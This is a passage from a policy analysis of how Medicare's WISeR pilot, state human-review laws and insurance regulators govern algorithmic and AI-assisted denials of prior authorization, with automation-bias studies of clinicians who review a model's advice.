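The last row follows from the guide's rule that any request made after 120 days is a new one. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* limits payment to one per patient for each service, however many times the provider resubmits. The guide's rule seems to allow a second fee if the company denies the new request too, so the two documents are hard to reconcile on this point.

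With these numbers, the company earns more by denying a valid request than by approving it unless resubmissions correct at least 98% of its false denials. The $2,250 is much less than the $8,200 that a Medicare Advantage plan saved in the earlier example. But a plan may have to pay for the care a refused patient needs later, and the WISeR company does not. The formula also doesn't subtract the cost of any treatment Medicare covers instead, so the fee can exceed a quarter of what the government actually saves.

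A company that returns its fee after a reversal ends up roughly where it would have been if it had approved the request. To remove the gain from false denials, CMS would have to impose an additional charge for each reversal. Ignoring review costs, a charge of $1,500 would be enough if providers got 60% of false denials reversed. If they got only 17.1% reversed, as in the earlier nursing example, the charge would have to be about $10,900.

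The quality multiplier is too small to fill that gap. Suppose a company correctly denies 2,000 requests and earns $4.5 million. It then wrongly denies another 1,000, and providers get 600 of those denials reversed. The remaining 400 bring its fees to $5.4 million. Even if its quality score falls from the top band to the bottom one, it keeps $4.86 million. That is $360,000 more than it earned from the correct denials, before subtracting the cost of the extra reviews.

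CMS also says it will audit decisions regularly, and it can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. These are much better safeguards than the multiplier, because an audit can find a false denial that nobody contested and a removed company would lose years of fees. How well they work depends on how many files CMS reads and whether it is willing to remove a company it cannot easily replace.

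CMS is also introducing exemptions for providers that make at least ten requests in an assessment period, if the company approves 90% of them. This spares careful doctors a lot of paperwork, but the company loses its fees from any provider it exempts. In the worked example, a provider with 100 requests, of which the company correctly denies eight, is worth $13,000 to the company. Denying three more would lower the approval rate to 89% and prevent the exemption, unless later approvals count towards the rate.

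### What happened with recovery auditors

Since the 2000s, Medicare has paid recovery audit contractors a percentage of the improper payments they find in bills it has already paid, between 9% and 12.5% in the early national contracts. The contractors also earn a fee for finding underpayments, which gives them some reason to look for money owed to providers. WISeR has no equivalent fee for approving care that should be approved.

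An auditor must return its fee if a provider overturns the finding at any level of appeal. In a 2013 report on the programme's first full years, HHS OIG found that providers appealed about 6% of the overpayments auditors identified and won 44% of those appeals. At those rates, an auditor with 1,000 findings would return the fee on about 26. If the unappealed findings were wrong just as often, the auditor would keep its fee on about 414 mistaken findings. They were probably wrong less often, since providers had good reason to appeal their strongest cases.

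Even the appeals that providers did file overwhelmed the system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2016 that appeals to Medicare's administrative law judges had grown from about 42,000 in 2010 to 432,000 in 2014. Recovery audits were a major cause of the increase. The law generally gives these judges 90 days to decide an appeal, and they missed that deadline in 96% of their 2014 decisions. Hospitals sued, and in 2018 a federal court ordered the health department to clear the backlog by the end of fiscal 2022.

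CMS had meanwhile offered hospitals 68% of the value of certain disputed claims if they dropped their appeals. Such a settlement pays hospitals sooner, but nobody decides whether the auditor was right. CMS also changed the auditors' contracts to delay their fees until the second level of appeal was over.

WISeR is better designed than Medicare's recovery audits in that CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before it calculates the final fees. This catches most resubmissions, and resubmitting is much easier than taking a case to a judge. But it gives providers less reason to appeal, which is a weakness. Recovery auditors question bills for care that patients have already had, so a hospital has a reason to fight for the money it lost, whereas a clinic that never performed the procedure has lost only the chance to bill for it. I therefore expect appeals to correct fewer false denials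 under WISeR, and the pilot to depend heavily on resubmissions.

### Backlogs and denials in the first year

The best records of the pilot's first months come from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed against CMS in March 2026. The EFF sought documents about the companies' contracts, software and accuracy. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS has since released letters challenging four of the six companies.

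| Company | What CMS raised between January and March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to providers or patients |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal still not working a month after its original deadline |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denial that raised questions |

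Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems after a late start and said they had not affected clinical review. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing its deadlines, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

Some patients waited far longer than three days. EFF found one request that went unanswered for 83 days, and Ohio providers described patients crying in pain while they waited. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. These accounts are good evidence of delay, but they come from providers who dislike the pilot, and Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish whether patients lost necessary care.

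Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. The payment formula would encourage such denials, but unfamiliar paperwork and a high share of invalid requests could also explain them. Innovaccer, by contrast, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. It would have earned no fees from those requests.

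In Texas, the approval rate was 62% at first and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis described by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. If both figures refer to the same requests, 58% of the initial refusals became approvals. The figures could mean that clinicians corrected the software before any denial went out, as human review is meant to do. But if the 62% already included clinicians' decisions, then either the clinicians first refused many valid requests or providers had left out records that they supplied later.

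It is also unclear how much the software matters. In Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, an engineer said that CMS employees were making the final decisions and that the technology had little or no role, but under CMS's own guide the companies make the decisions. In a June letter, House Democrats asked CMS for the rates at which providers appealed and overturned denials, and for the share of denied requests that Medicare eventually paid (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Those figures would help show how often companies lose their fees.

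### Medicare's case for paying by results

CMS estimated that 7.66% of traditional Medicare's payments in fiscal 2024, about $31.7 billion, were improper. That total covers every kind of service and includes many payments for which providers lacked adequate records, so it is not an estimate of fraud. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, put spending on the narrower category of services with minimal benefit at $5.8 billion in 2022, according to Health Recon Connect.

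Skin substitutes are the strongest example. Medicare's spending on them outside hospital stays rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, an increase that is very hard to explain by a rise in the number of wounds. A company paid a flat fee would have little reason to look hard for waste or fraud. CMS can also point out that its regional contractors, which are paid for the cost of their reviews, did not prevent the increase in spending.

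However, CMS also cut the price of skin substitutes sharply in January 2026, the month the pilot began. Anyone measuring a fall in spending will therefore need to separate the effect of review from the effect of lower prices. Under the payment guide, CMS partly accounts for this by adjusting old claims to current prices, and it can also choose to use only claims from after a major policy change.

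Physicians object to the choice of services as well as to the fees. APMA, the podiatrists' association, strongly opposes the pilot and asked CMS to exclude a common procedure for clearing dead tissue from wounds. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (2026), Yaver argues that the pilot creates administrative barriers and delays for the patients who most need care. Paying the firms for correct approvals as well as correct denials, judged independently from a sample of files, would answer part of the objection to the fees while keeping review. It would cost more to run, and providers would still have to do the paperwork.

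### Congress and the courts

In May 2026, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the notice creating the pilot was a rule, which CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. That conclusion allowed Congress to vote on repealing the notice. The Senate rejected repeal in July by 50 votes to 46, with Republicans defending the pilot (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

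Some Republicans also opposed the pilot. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running.

EFF's suit seeks records and cannot stop the pilot. Other suits challenge the pilot itself, partly over the conflict of interest in paying companies for denials, but the National Law Review reported in mid-2026 that no court had suspended it. The stopgap law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents in Congress another chance to cut off the pilot's funding. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services. An internal planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among the possible additions.

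## Laws that require a human to make the denial, and tests of human review

Medicare's pilot requires a clinician to review a request before a company refuses it on medical grounds, but not before the company approves it. The rules for Medicare Advantage plans and a growing number of state laws make the same distinction. How well these requirements protect patients depends mostly on what the clinician has to do before signing a denial. Experiments on doctors who check a model's advice suggest that clinicians would miss many wrong recommendations.

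### Medicare's rules for private plans

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to judge medical necessity using traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and each patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Where those criteria are not fully established, a plan can write its own, but it must publish them free of charge, cite good clinical evidence, and show that the benefits to patients are highly likely to outweigh any harm, including harm from delayed care. Before a plan refuses care on medical grounds, a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review the decision.

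Plans asked whether they could still use algorithms. In *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo sent to all plans that February, CMS answered that software may assist with a decision but the plan remains responsible for following the rules. The memo's main example resembles the nH Predict lawsuits. A tool may predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but the plan can't end her coverage on that prediction alone. It has to reassess her and find that she no longer needs that level of care. If she uses the fast-track appeal, the plan has the burden of proving that it was right to end coverage.

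The memo therefore bars plans from using the predicted date as a cut-off. It doesn't stop them from using the prediction to decide when to reassess the patient, and more frequent reviews give them more chances to end coverage by mistake.

A less noticed passage may restrict models more. CMS wrote that a tool should only help a plan apply its published criteria, and that AI cannot shift those criteria over time. If a model trained on past decisions scores requests lower when the patient lives with a relative, and the plan refuses requests with low scores, the plan is applying a criterion it has never published and that perhaps nobody there knows about. A plan could easily comply with this passage using a rules engine, but would find it hard with a model that learns its own patterns.

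CMS has also proposed collecting data on plans' internal criteria. According to CMS's *Response to comments (60-day)*, the proposed definition covers any "policy, tool, guidelines, or information" that a plan uses to decide medical necessity and that does not come from CMS. This definition seems broad enough to include a predictive model.

In April 2025, the agency announced that it would not finalise a further proposal on AI (CMS, 2025). The proposal would have required plans to provide services equitably whether a human or an AI system was involved, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Rule for CY 2026 Highlights AI*. Patil and Graham, in *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*, criticised the omission of this and other limits on prior authorization. Dropping the AI proposal probably makes little practical difference, because other federal law already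 prohibits discrimination in health programmes and the 2024 memo had told plans to check their tools for bias before using them.

### From "sole basis" to "wholly or partly"

State laws differ in how much they let software contribute to a denial. Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) prohibits using an AI-based algorithm as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds. *California SB 1120* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on medical grounds, without the "sole basis" qualifier.

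As filed in January 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* would have banned using an AI-based algorithm as the sole basis for a denial. A Senate committee rewrote it to bar insurers' reviewers from using automated systems even to suggest a denial or help make one. The committee's version would also have required insurers to tell patients whether and how they had used AI in any part of the claims process. The final act, which passed by 30 votes to 0 in the Senate and 116 to 13 in the House, dropped both provisions and instead prohibits reviewers from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination."

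It is unclear whether that wording still allows software to recommend a denial to a doctor. The word "partly" suggests that it doesn't, as does the act's definition of an automated system, which includes systems that only make recommendations. But legislators removed "suggest" and "recommend" from the ban itself, and an insurer could argue that they did so to permit recommendations.

Arizona's bill changed the most before becoming law. An early version would have prohibited using AI to deny a claim on any ground involving medical judgement, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. The version that became law, Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), does not mention AI. It requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical denial individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. It took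 effect after June 30, 2026.

Maryland already required a physician, or a panel that included one, to make every medical denial. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) added rules for software. Under the enacted law, software may not deny, delay or modify care or replace the health care provider's role in the decision, according to *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, a presentation by Kwei, a Maryland insurance official.

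Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted more than 280 bills on AI in health care, 29 of which had become law in 20 states. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven new laws that restrict how health insurers use AI in coverage decisions. Most are worded more like Nebraska's law than California's. In Alabama and Iowa, AI cannot be the only basis for a denial. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) reports that Georgia expressly allows AI to be used in decisions, provided that a clinician participates in the review before a denial and the AI does not override the clinician's judgement. Utah copied Arizona's requirement of independent judgement.

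| Law | Limit on software | What the human must do | Software covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | May not deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds | Consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances | AI, algorithms and other software |
| Texas SB 815 | May not make a denial, wholly or partly | The act adds no duty | Any algorithm that makes or recommends decisions |
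| Maryland HB 820 | May not deny, delay or modify care | Make the decision, under older law | AI, algorithms and other software |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Not mentioned | Review each denial and use independent medical judgement | Any source of recommendations |
| Nebraska LB 77 | May not be the sole basis | Make the denial, with suitable training or expertise | AI-based algorithms |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | May not be the sole basis | Review and approve the denial | AI systems |
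| Washington SB 5395 | Insurer may not rely solely on it | Consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances | AI |

### What the human has to do

The difference between "sole" and "any" matters less than it appears to. Suppose a program marks 100 requests for refusal, and a doctor signs all 100 in a few minutes without opening the records. In Nebraska, the insurer would argue that the software was not the sole basis for the denials, because a doctor agreed. In California, it would argue that the doctor, not the software, made the denials. If a signature is enough to count as review, the insurer can win both arguments.

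How the law describes the human's task makes more difference. Clinicians in California and Washington must consider three things, two of which require information about the individual patient, so a doctor who denies a claim without opening the file breaks the law whatever the software did. Arizona's independent-judgement rule should have the same result. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) is weaker because it requires "human review and approval of the denial", which describes someone confirming a decision that already exists. A pending Oklahoma bill is weaker still. It would require a qualified person to review each determination but, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions*, it would not require independent judgement or stop the reviewer from relying on the AI's output.

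Another advantage of Arizona's rule is that it covers recommendations from any source, so an insurer can't escape it by having a nurse retype the model's recommendation or by insisting that its software isn't AI. Cigna argued that PxDx isn't AI. PxDx might fall outside Nebraska's law on "artificial intelligence-based" algorithms, but it exactly fits Texas's definition of an algorithm as a computerised set of steps.

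Most of these laws apply only to medical necessity. An insurer can still let software refuse a request because of a missing form or an out-of-network facility, and Texas also exempts fraud detection and administrative support. These exemptions make sense for duplicate bills, which don't need a doctor's review, but they also give insurers a reason to classify doubtful denials as administrative. Maryland's ban, as written, is broader because it does not mention medical necessity. The Maryland Hospital Association's *Workgroup to Study the Rise in Adverse Decisions MHA Comment Letter* (2026) warns that medical denials are only a fraction of the denials that affect patients, and recommends that the state also collect data on administrative and partial denials.

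Read literally, the word "delay" in the California and Maryland laws might forbid a program from approving some requests immediately and sending the rest to a doctor. If it approves 70 of 100 requests and sends 30 to a doctor, those 30 patients wait because the program did not identify their need for care. Regulators are unlikely to read the laws so literally, since nearly every automated system works this way and the alternative would be to make all 100 patients wait.

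### Why approvals remain automatic

Nearly all of these duties apply only when an insurer is about to deny a request. Colorado expressly allows AI to assist with "expedited approvals", and Iowa lets it carry out the first review of a request. The California law is more naturally read as still allowing software to approve requests. One sentence, read alone, would let only a clinician determine medical necessity, which would end automatic approvals, but it refers back to an older provision that covers only decisions to deny or change a request.

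Requiring human review only for denials makes sense because a false denial of a nursing stay does much more harm than a false approval. It also lets patients with simple cases get a quick answer. But nobody has to look for errors in the approvals. Several laws require periodic checks of a tool's accuracy, which could catch these errors, but a plan that investigates only denials will not know how much it wastes on care its policies don't cover.

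Requiring a doctor to make denials also makes them more expensive, but the effect depends on the size of the claim. In the earlier nursing example, a plan saved $8,200 on average by denying a $10,000 claim. If a proper review costs $200 and automatic approval costs nothing, the plan would gain by sending a request to the doctor whenever the chance of a denial was above 2.4%. For the $350 test in the PxDx example, where a denial saved $317.50 before the cost of review, the chance would have to exceed 63%. The requirement would therefore lead the insurer to approve most of the cheap tests automatically, but would hardly change how it handles nursing stays, where mistakes are most harmful.

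An insurer could respond by automating more approvals, referring more cases to its doctors, or having the doctors sign faster. Referring more cases can force the doctors to sign faster. If four doctors each spend eight hours a day reviewing a total of 300 referred requests, they have about six minutes for each request. If the software approves fewer requests and refers 600, they have about three. Hiring four more doctors would restore the six minutes, but neither the Texas nor the Arizona act requires an insurer to do so.

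Nebraska's law changes the incentive by treating a request as authorised if the insurer misses its deadline, generally seven days, or 72 hours in urgent cases until 2028. A backlog then leads to extra approvals rather than long waits. The Maryland Hospital Association wants the same rule in its state. However, the rule also makes hasty denials more attractive, because a doctor who refuses a $10,000 request unread just before the deadline saves the plan money it would have to spend if the deadline passed.

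Nebraska also prohibits paying review companies, or rewarding or penalising individual reviewers, based on the volume of their denials. A company could not use a payment formula like the Medicare pilot's there. But a target for the average length of a nursing stay, such as the one STAT reported at naviHealth, might be allowed because it is not defined in terms of denials.

### What insurers have done so far

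The evidence is best for automated approval. In the NAIC survey, far more insurers used or were considering AI for approving prior authorizations than for denying them, and MACPAC heard the same from states and Medicaid plans. The laws encourage this pattern but may not have caused it. Survey responses were due in January 2025, before any of these laws except California's had passed, and insurers already had to consider older physician-review rules and the risk of lawsuits.

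There is little evidence that human-review laws lead insurers to refer more cases to human reviewers. The Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's 2021 test of a tool that set some requests aside for reviewers coincided with more denials, but the company was not responding to a new AI law. Arizona's legislative budget analysts said they could not estimate the effect of their state's bill in advance.

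Cigna's PxDx system is the closest thing to a test of whether requiring human review leads to faster sign-off. Many states already required a doctor to review medical denials when Cigna's doctors were reportedly signing them in an average of 1.2 seconds each. No court has decided whether that account is accurate.

In Maryland, insurers reversed or regulators overturned 49.9% of the medical denials that people challenged through the state's grievance process in 2024, according to the Maryland Hospital Association. Physicians were already legally responsible for all of those denials. Some of the reversals may have followed new records, but the rate gives reason to doubt that requiring a physician is enough to make denials reliable.

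Maryland may soon have better evidence. *Workgroup to Study the Rise in Adverse Decisions* (Grant and Rivkin, 2025), a presentation by two Maryland officials, reports 111,426 medical denials in 2024, 2.1% more than in 2023. Denials of nursing facility care rose from 135 to 238. These figures predate HB 820, so they provide a baseline. Since October 2025, insurers have also had to report whether they used AI or other software in making denials (Maryland Insurance Administration, *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances*, 2025). Yet in September 2026, the hospitals were still asking where in the process insurers used AI and whether it was contributing to the rise in denials.

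A yes-or-no answer about whether AI was used in a denial doesn't show what the AI did. The answer would be "yes" for a model that recommended the denial and for one that only sorted the incoming mail. Washington will require insurers to report the percentage of prior authorization denials that AI aided, which has the same weakness. Colorado's requirement is better because insurers will have to tell the state at which points in the process they use AI and whether a human must approve a denial.

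### Experiments on people who check a model's advice

The relevant experiments mostly concern diagnosis, so applying their results to insurance claims involves some guesswork. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's advice when they should not.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

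If experienced claims doctors performed like the experienced radiologists, they would uphold more than half of the model's wrong denials. The comparison is loose. A claims doctor often has only to approve or refuse, which should be easier to get right than a radiologist's choice among several grades. But the radiologists had no employer that saved money when they agreed with the suggestion.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a larger experiment, found a smaller effect. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The drop was 9.1 points when the model also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on, but the difference between the two drops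 could easily be due to chance. An accurate model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them.

Training does not seem to solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in AI. Half could consult ChatGPT advice with errors planted in three of six cases, and they scored 73% on average. The other half, whose advice had no errors, averaged 85%. The study had no untrained doctors for comparison, so training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it did not eliminate it.

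### Measures that might improve review

One remedy is to make the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's advice. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so this did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Deciding first might still be worthwhile for claims, because missing a wrongful denial is usually the more harmful mistake.

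*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested similar measures on 199 people recruited online, who chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. People relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask to see it than when they were given explanations. They liked the most effective designs least. An insurer with a backlog might also dislike those designs, and no law in the table requires any of these measures.

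Giving reviewers more time may prevent fewer errors than expected. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. Wrong AI advice overturned initially correct answers at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. These experts had looked at the images, so the finding does not justify a doctor signing a denial after a second or two. A minimum review time would prevent such quick sign-offs, but a doctor could let the time pass without reviewing the claim.

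Some older evidence supports making reviewers answer for their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. California law takes a similar approach by requiring denial letters to give clinical reasons and, when sent to a doctor, the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A written reason is useful only if the reviewer writes it, and a language model can now draft a plausible one for every file, including those nobody has read.

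*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. In all three, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. If the same is true of doctors who review claims, a nurse's recommendation to deny needs as much independent checking as a model's, and Arizona was right to cover both in its rule.

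None of these studies tested blind re-review, in which a second doctor decides the same case without knowing the first decision. It would suit claims well, because the first reviewer normally knows that the software declined to approve the request. An insurer could hide that fact by mixing in some requests that the software had approved. It could also add 30 files in which an outside panel had already agreed that the care was owed. If a doctor refused 15 of those, the insurer would know, without waiting for appeals, that the doctor's false denial rate was about 50%. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

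### Enforcement

Regulators have several ways to check compliance. California regulators can inspect an insurer's tools, must cover compliance in their periodic on-site surveys, and can impose an administrative penalty for each failure. Texas and Nebraska can audit automated systems at any time. Colorado will require systems to keep audit logs. A 2026 Maryland law lets the insurance commissioner investigate significant increases in denials, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. The law also adds nursing and rehabilitation admissions to the commissioner's annual report, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Summary of Insurance Laws Enacted in 2026* (2026). CMS does not yet collect this kind of detail for Medicare Advantage.

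Arizona's law is strongly worded but adds no new penalty, audit power or reporting duty. The state's regulator would have to rely on powers from elsewhere in state law, and would need to establish what a medical director was thinking. A log of which records the director opened, and for how long, would be much better evidence than a statement that the judgement was independent.

The Arizona, Texas and Colorado acts also don't give patients a new right to sue, though patients may be able to sue under other laws, as one plaintiff in the Cigna case is doing under California's unfair competition statute. Laws that require human review mainly punish a defective process. If a doctor reads the whole file, thinks about it independently and still wrongly refuses a nursing stay, the insurer has complied with those laws and keeps the money it saved.

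### The people state laws do not reach

State insurance laws largely do not apply to self-funded employer plans. Maryland's denial data, for example, cover only fully insured commercial plans. Grant and Rivkin say these plans covered about 17.4% of the state's residents under 65 in 2024, roughly a third of the commercial market. The regulator receives no data from self-funded plans or from the plans of federal employees.

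State laws also leave gaps in public programmes. HB 820 does not apply to Maryland's Medicaid managed care plans, though the Maryland Hospital Association notes that the plans' contracts contain general rules on AI. California's law covers Medicaid plans only if the state obtains any federal approvals it needs. States have little power over Medicare Advantage, because federal standards override theirs.

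The Maryland hospitals have proposed a way around that last limit. From 2027, the state will give certain Medicare Advantage plans a discount on hospital rates, and the hospitals want the discount limited to plans that meet standards for prior authorization and denials. Plans could decline the discount and ignore the standards, so the state would be setting a condition for a subsidy rather than regulating Medicare.

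An administrator that works for both insured and self-funded plans might apply one review process to everyone, which would extend the benefit of a state law to people the law doesn't cover. It could just as easily run two processes. Without data from self-funded plans, a state can't tell which the administrator chose.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed officials to identify state laws they considered too burdensome, tie some broadband funding to states' AI laws, and draft legislation for a national standard.

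An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. A court would have to find the statute unlawful, or Congress would have to override it. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in May that Congress had not passed significant legislation on AI in health care, and state legislatures continued to enact insurance laws after the order.

The McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945 also makes it harder for a general federal AI law to override state claims-review laws. Under the Act, a federal statute normally does not displace a state law regulating the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. Congress could meet that condition by naming insurance in its AI bill. If it didn't, states would have a good argument that their laws survived.

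The wording of the state law would also matter. A ban on AI denials, like Nebraska's, is plainly a law about AI. Arizona's act would be much harder to describe that way, because it regulates medical directors and applies equally to a model, a nurse and a consultant. Its sponsors dropped an explicit ban on AI before it passed, and the rule they ended up with may be the one most likely to last.

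## State insurance regulators' examinations of AI claims systems

State insurance departments enforce most of the human-review laws, and they inspected claims handling long before those laws passed. Many have also set out how they expect insurers to govern AI, and twelve states spent much of 2026 testing a questionnaire about it. The questionnaire should make it harder for an insurer to hide a model from its regulator, but it has no question about how many valid claims the insurer refuses because of the model.

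### What examiners can demand

A state insurance department can examine an insurer's finances or its treatment of customers. An examination of customer treatment, called a market conduct examination, is more likely to find wrongful denials. Examiners typically compare each decision in a sample of claim files with the policy, the law and the insurer's own procedures. They can also demand internal records and question employees.

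Examiners are much more likely to notice a pattern of wrongful denials if they sample only denied claims. Suppose an insurer decides 100,000 claims and denies 10,000, 2,000 of them wrongly. A random sample of 100 claims would contain about two wrongful denials, which could easily pass for isolated mistakes. A random sample of 100 denials would contain about 20. But even those 20 files might not reveal the cause, because a file can contain a doctor's signature but no record of what the software recommended.

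Examinations can end in an informal agreement, a voluntary compliance plan, restitution to customers, a fine or an order to stop a practice. Allstate's settlement over Colossus followed a multistate examination. Published orders probably understate how often examiners find problems with automated decisions, because departments can resolve matters informally and keep much of the evidence confidential.

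### The 2023 bulletin

In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin applies only in states that issue their own version. By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had done so, according to NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own regulations or guidance.

Wisconsin OCI's version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), is typical. The state's insurance commissioner expects each insurer to have a written programme for AI that makes or supports decisions about customers. The programme should make senior managers accountable and require the insurer to keep an inventory of predictive models, document how it developed and uses them, and test them before and after they go into use. Repeated testing matters because of model drift, the loss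 of accuracy when new claims stop resembling the ones a model learned from.

The bulletin explains how regulators apply existing law, and it lets insurers show compliance in ways other than those it describes. A department that wants to punish an insurer for a badly tested model would therefore still have to show that the insurer broke an underlying law, such as the state's ban on unfair claims settlement practices. *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025) reported that consumer advocates called the NAIC's work on AI "devoid of any guidance". That criticism is too harsh about governance but fair about error rates, because the bulletin expects insurers to test for errors but sets no maximum error rate.

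Insurers can scale their controls to the risk, which they may judge partly by how far humans take part in the final decision. This makes sense if the human can change the outcome. But an insurer whose doctors sign whatever the software recommends could use those signatures to justify weaker controls on it.

### Responsibility for vendors' tools

An insurer remains responsible for its decisions even when it buys the software from a vendor. Under the bulletin, the insurer should investigate the vendor and, where possible, negotiate a contract that allows audits and requires the vendor to cooperate with regulators. Those terms may be hard to get. Humana, for example, used a tool from naviHealth, which is owned by Humana's competitor UnitedHealth and so has an obvious reason to guard its methods.

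A faulty tool from a shared supplier can also affect many insurers at once. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, warned regulators in August 2026 that each company may see only its own dependence on such a supplier. Regulators who examine insurers one at a time would be slow to find the fault.

In December 2025 an NAIC group proposed regulating data and model vendors directly, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025). On behalf of life insurers, Gyger and Bayerle objected in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026) that a compulsory scheme was unnecessary because the bulletin already covered vendors. But the bulletin relies on contracts between insurers and vendors, so it does little to help a small insurer when a large vendor refuses to open its records.

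### What the questionnaire asks

The September 2026 draft of NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* consists of four optional forms that regulators can use in an examination or a separate inquiry. In the first, an insurer reports how many AI systems it has in each part of the business, with separate rows for claim decisions, prior authorization and fraud. The insurer also provides an inventory of each model's name, use, risk level and effect on consumers. NAIC made the request for this inventory explicit only after the pilot had begun, according to a summary of changes to the supplement.

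The second form is about governance. Its questions on systems that affect consumers directly cover whether a human is in the loop, how the insurer finds and corrects errors, and whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question is useful because a company that automates half of its reviews and dismisses half of its doctors gives the remaining doctors no more time per file.

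Insurers fill out a separate form for high-risk models, stating who built each model, whether the insurer can modify it, when the insurer last tested it, and whether any regulator has acted against the company over it. The last form lists the data each model uses.

The high-risk form has questions about accuracy, but none that separate false denials from false approvals. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, 900 of them valid. One model refuses 50 valid requests and another approves 50 invalid ones, and neither makes any other errors. Both are 95% accurate, so a regulator who saw only the accuracy figures could not tell them apart. At the earlier costs of $40,000 for a false denial and $10,000 for a false approval, the first model does $2 million of harm and the second wastes $500,000.

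States may add their own questions, so an examiner could ask for both rates. The insurer might not know them, but a state could reasonably require it to have independent doctors review a random sample of denials, as HHS OIG's auditors did.

Insurers also have considerable control over which models examiners look at. They set the criteria for high risk, and a regulator may let them choose the materiality threshold for the first form. The draft defines materiality as the dollar amount that would influence an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. By that standard, the $10.5 million of wrongly refused tests in the earlier PxDx example might be immaterial for a very large insurer. Regulators can avoid this by setting the threshold themselves and not applying it to models that affect consumers.

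### The 2026 pilot

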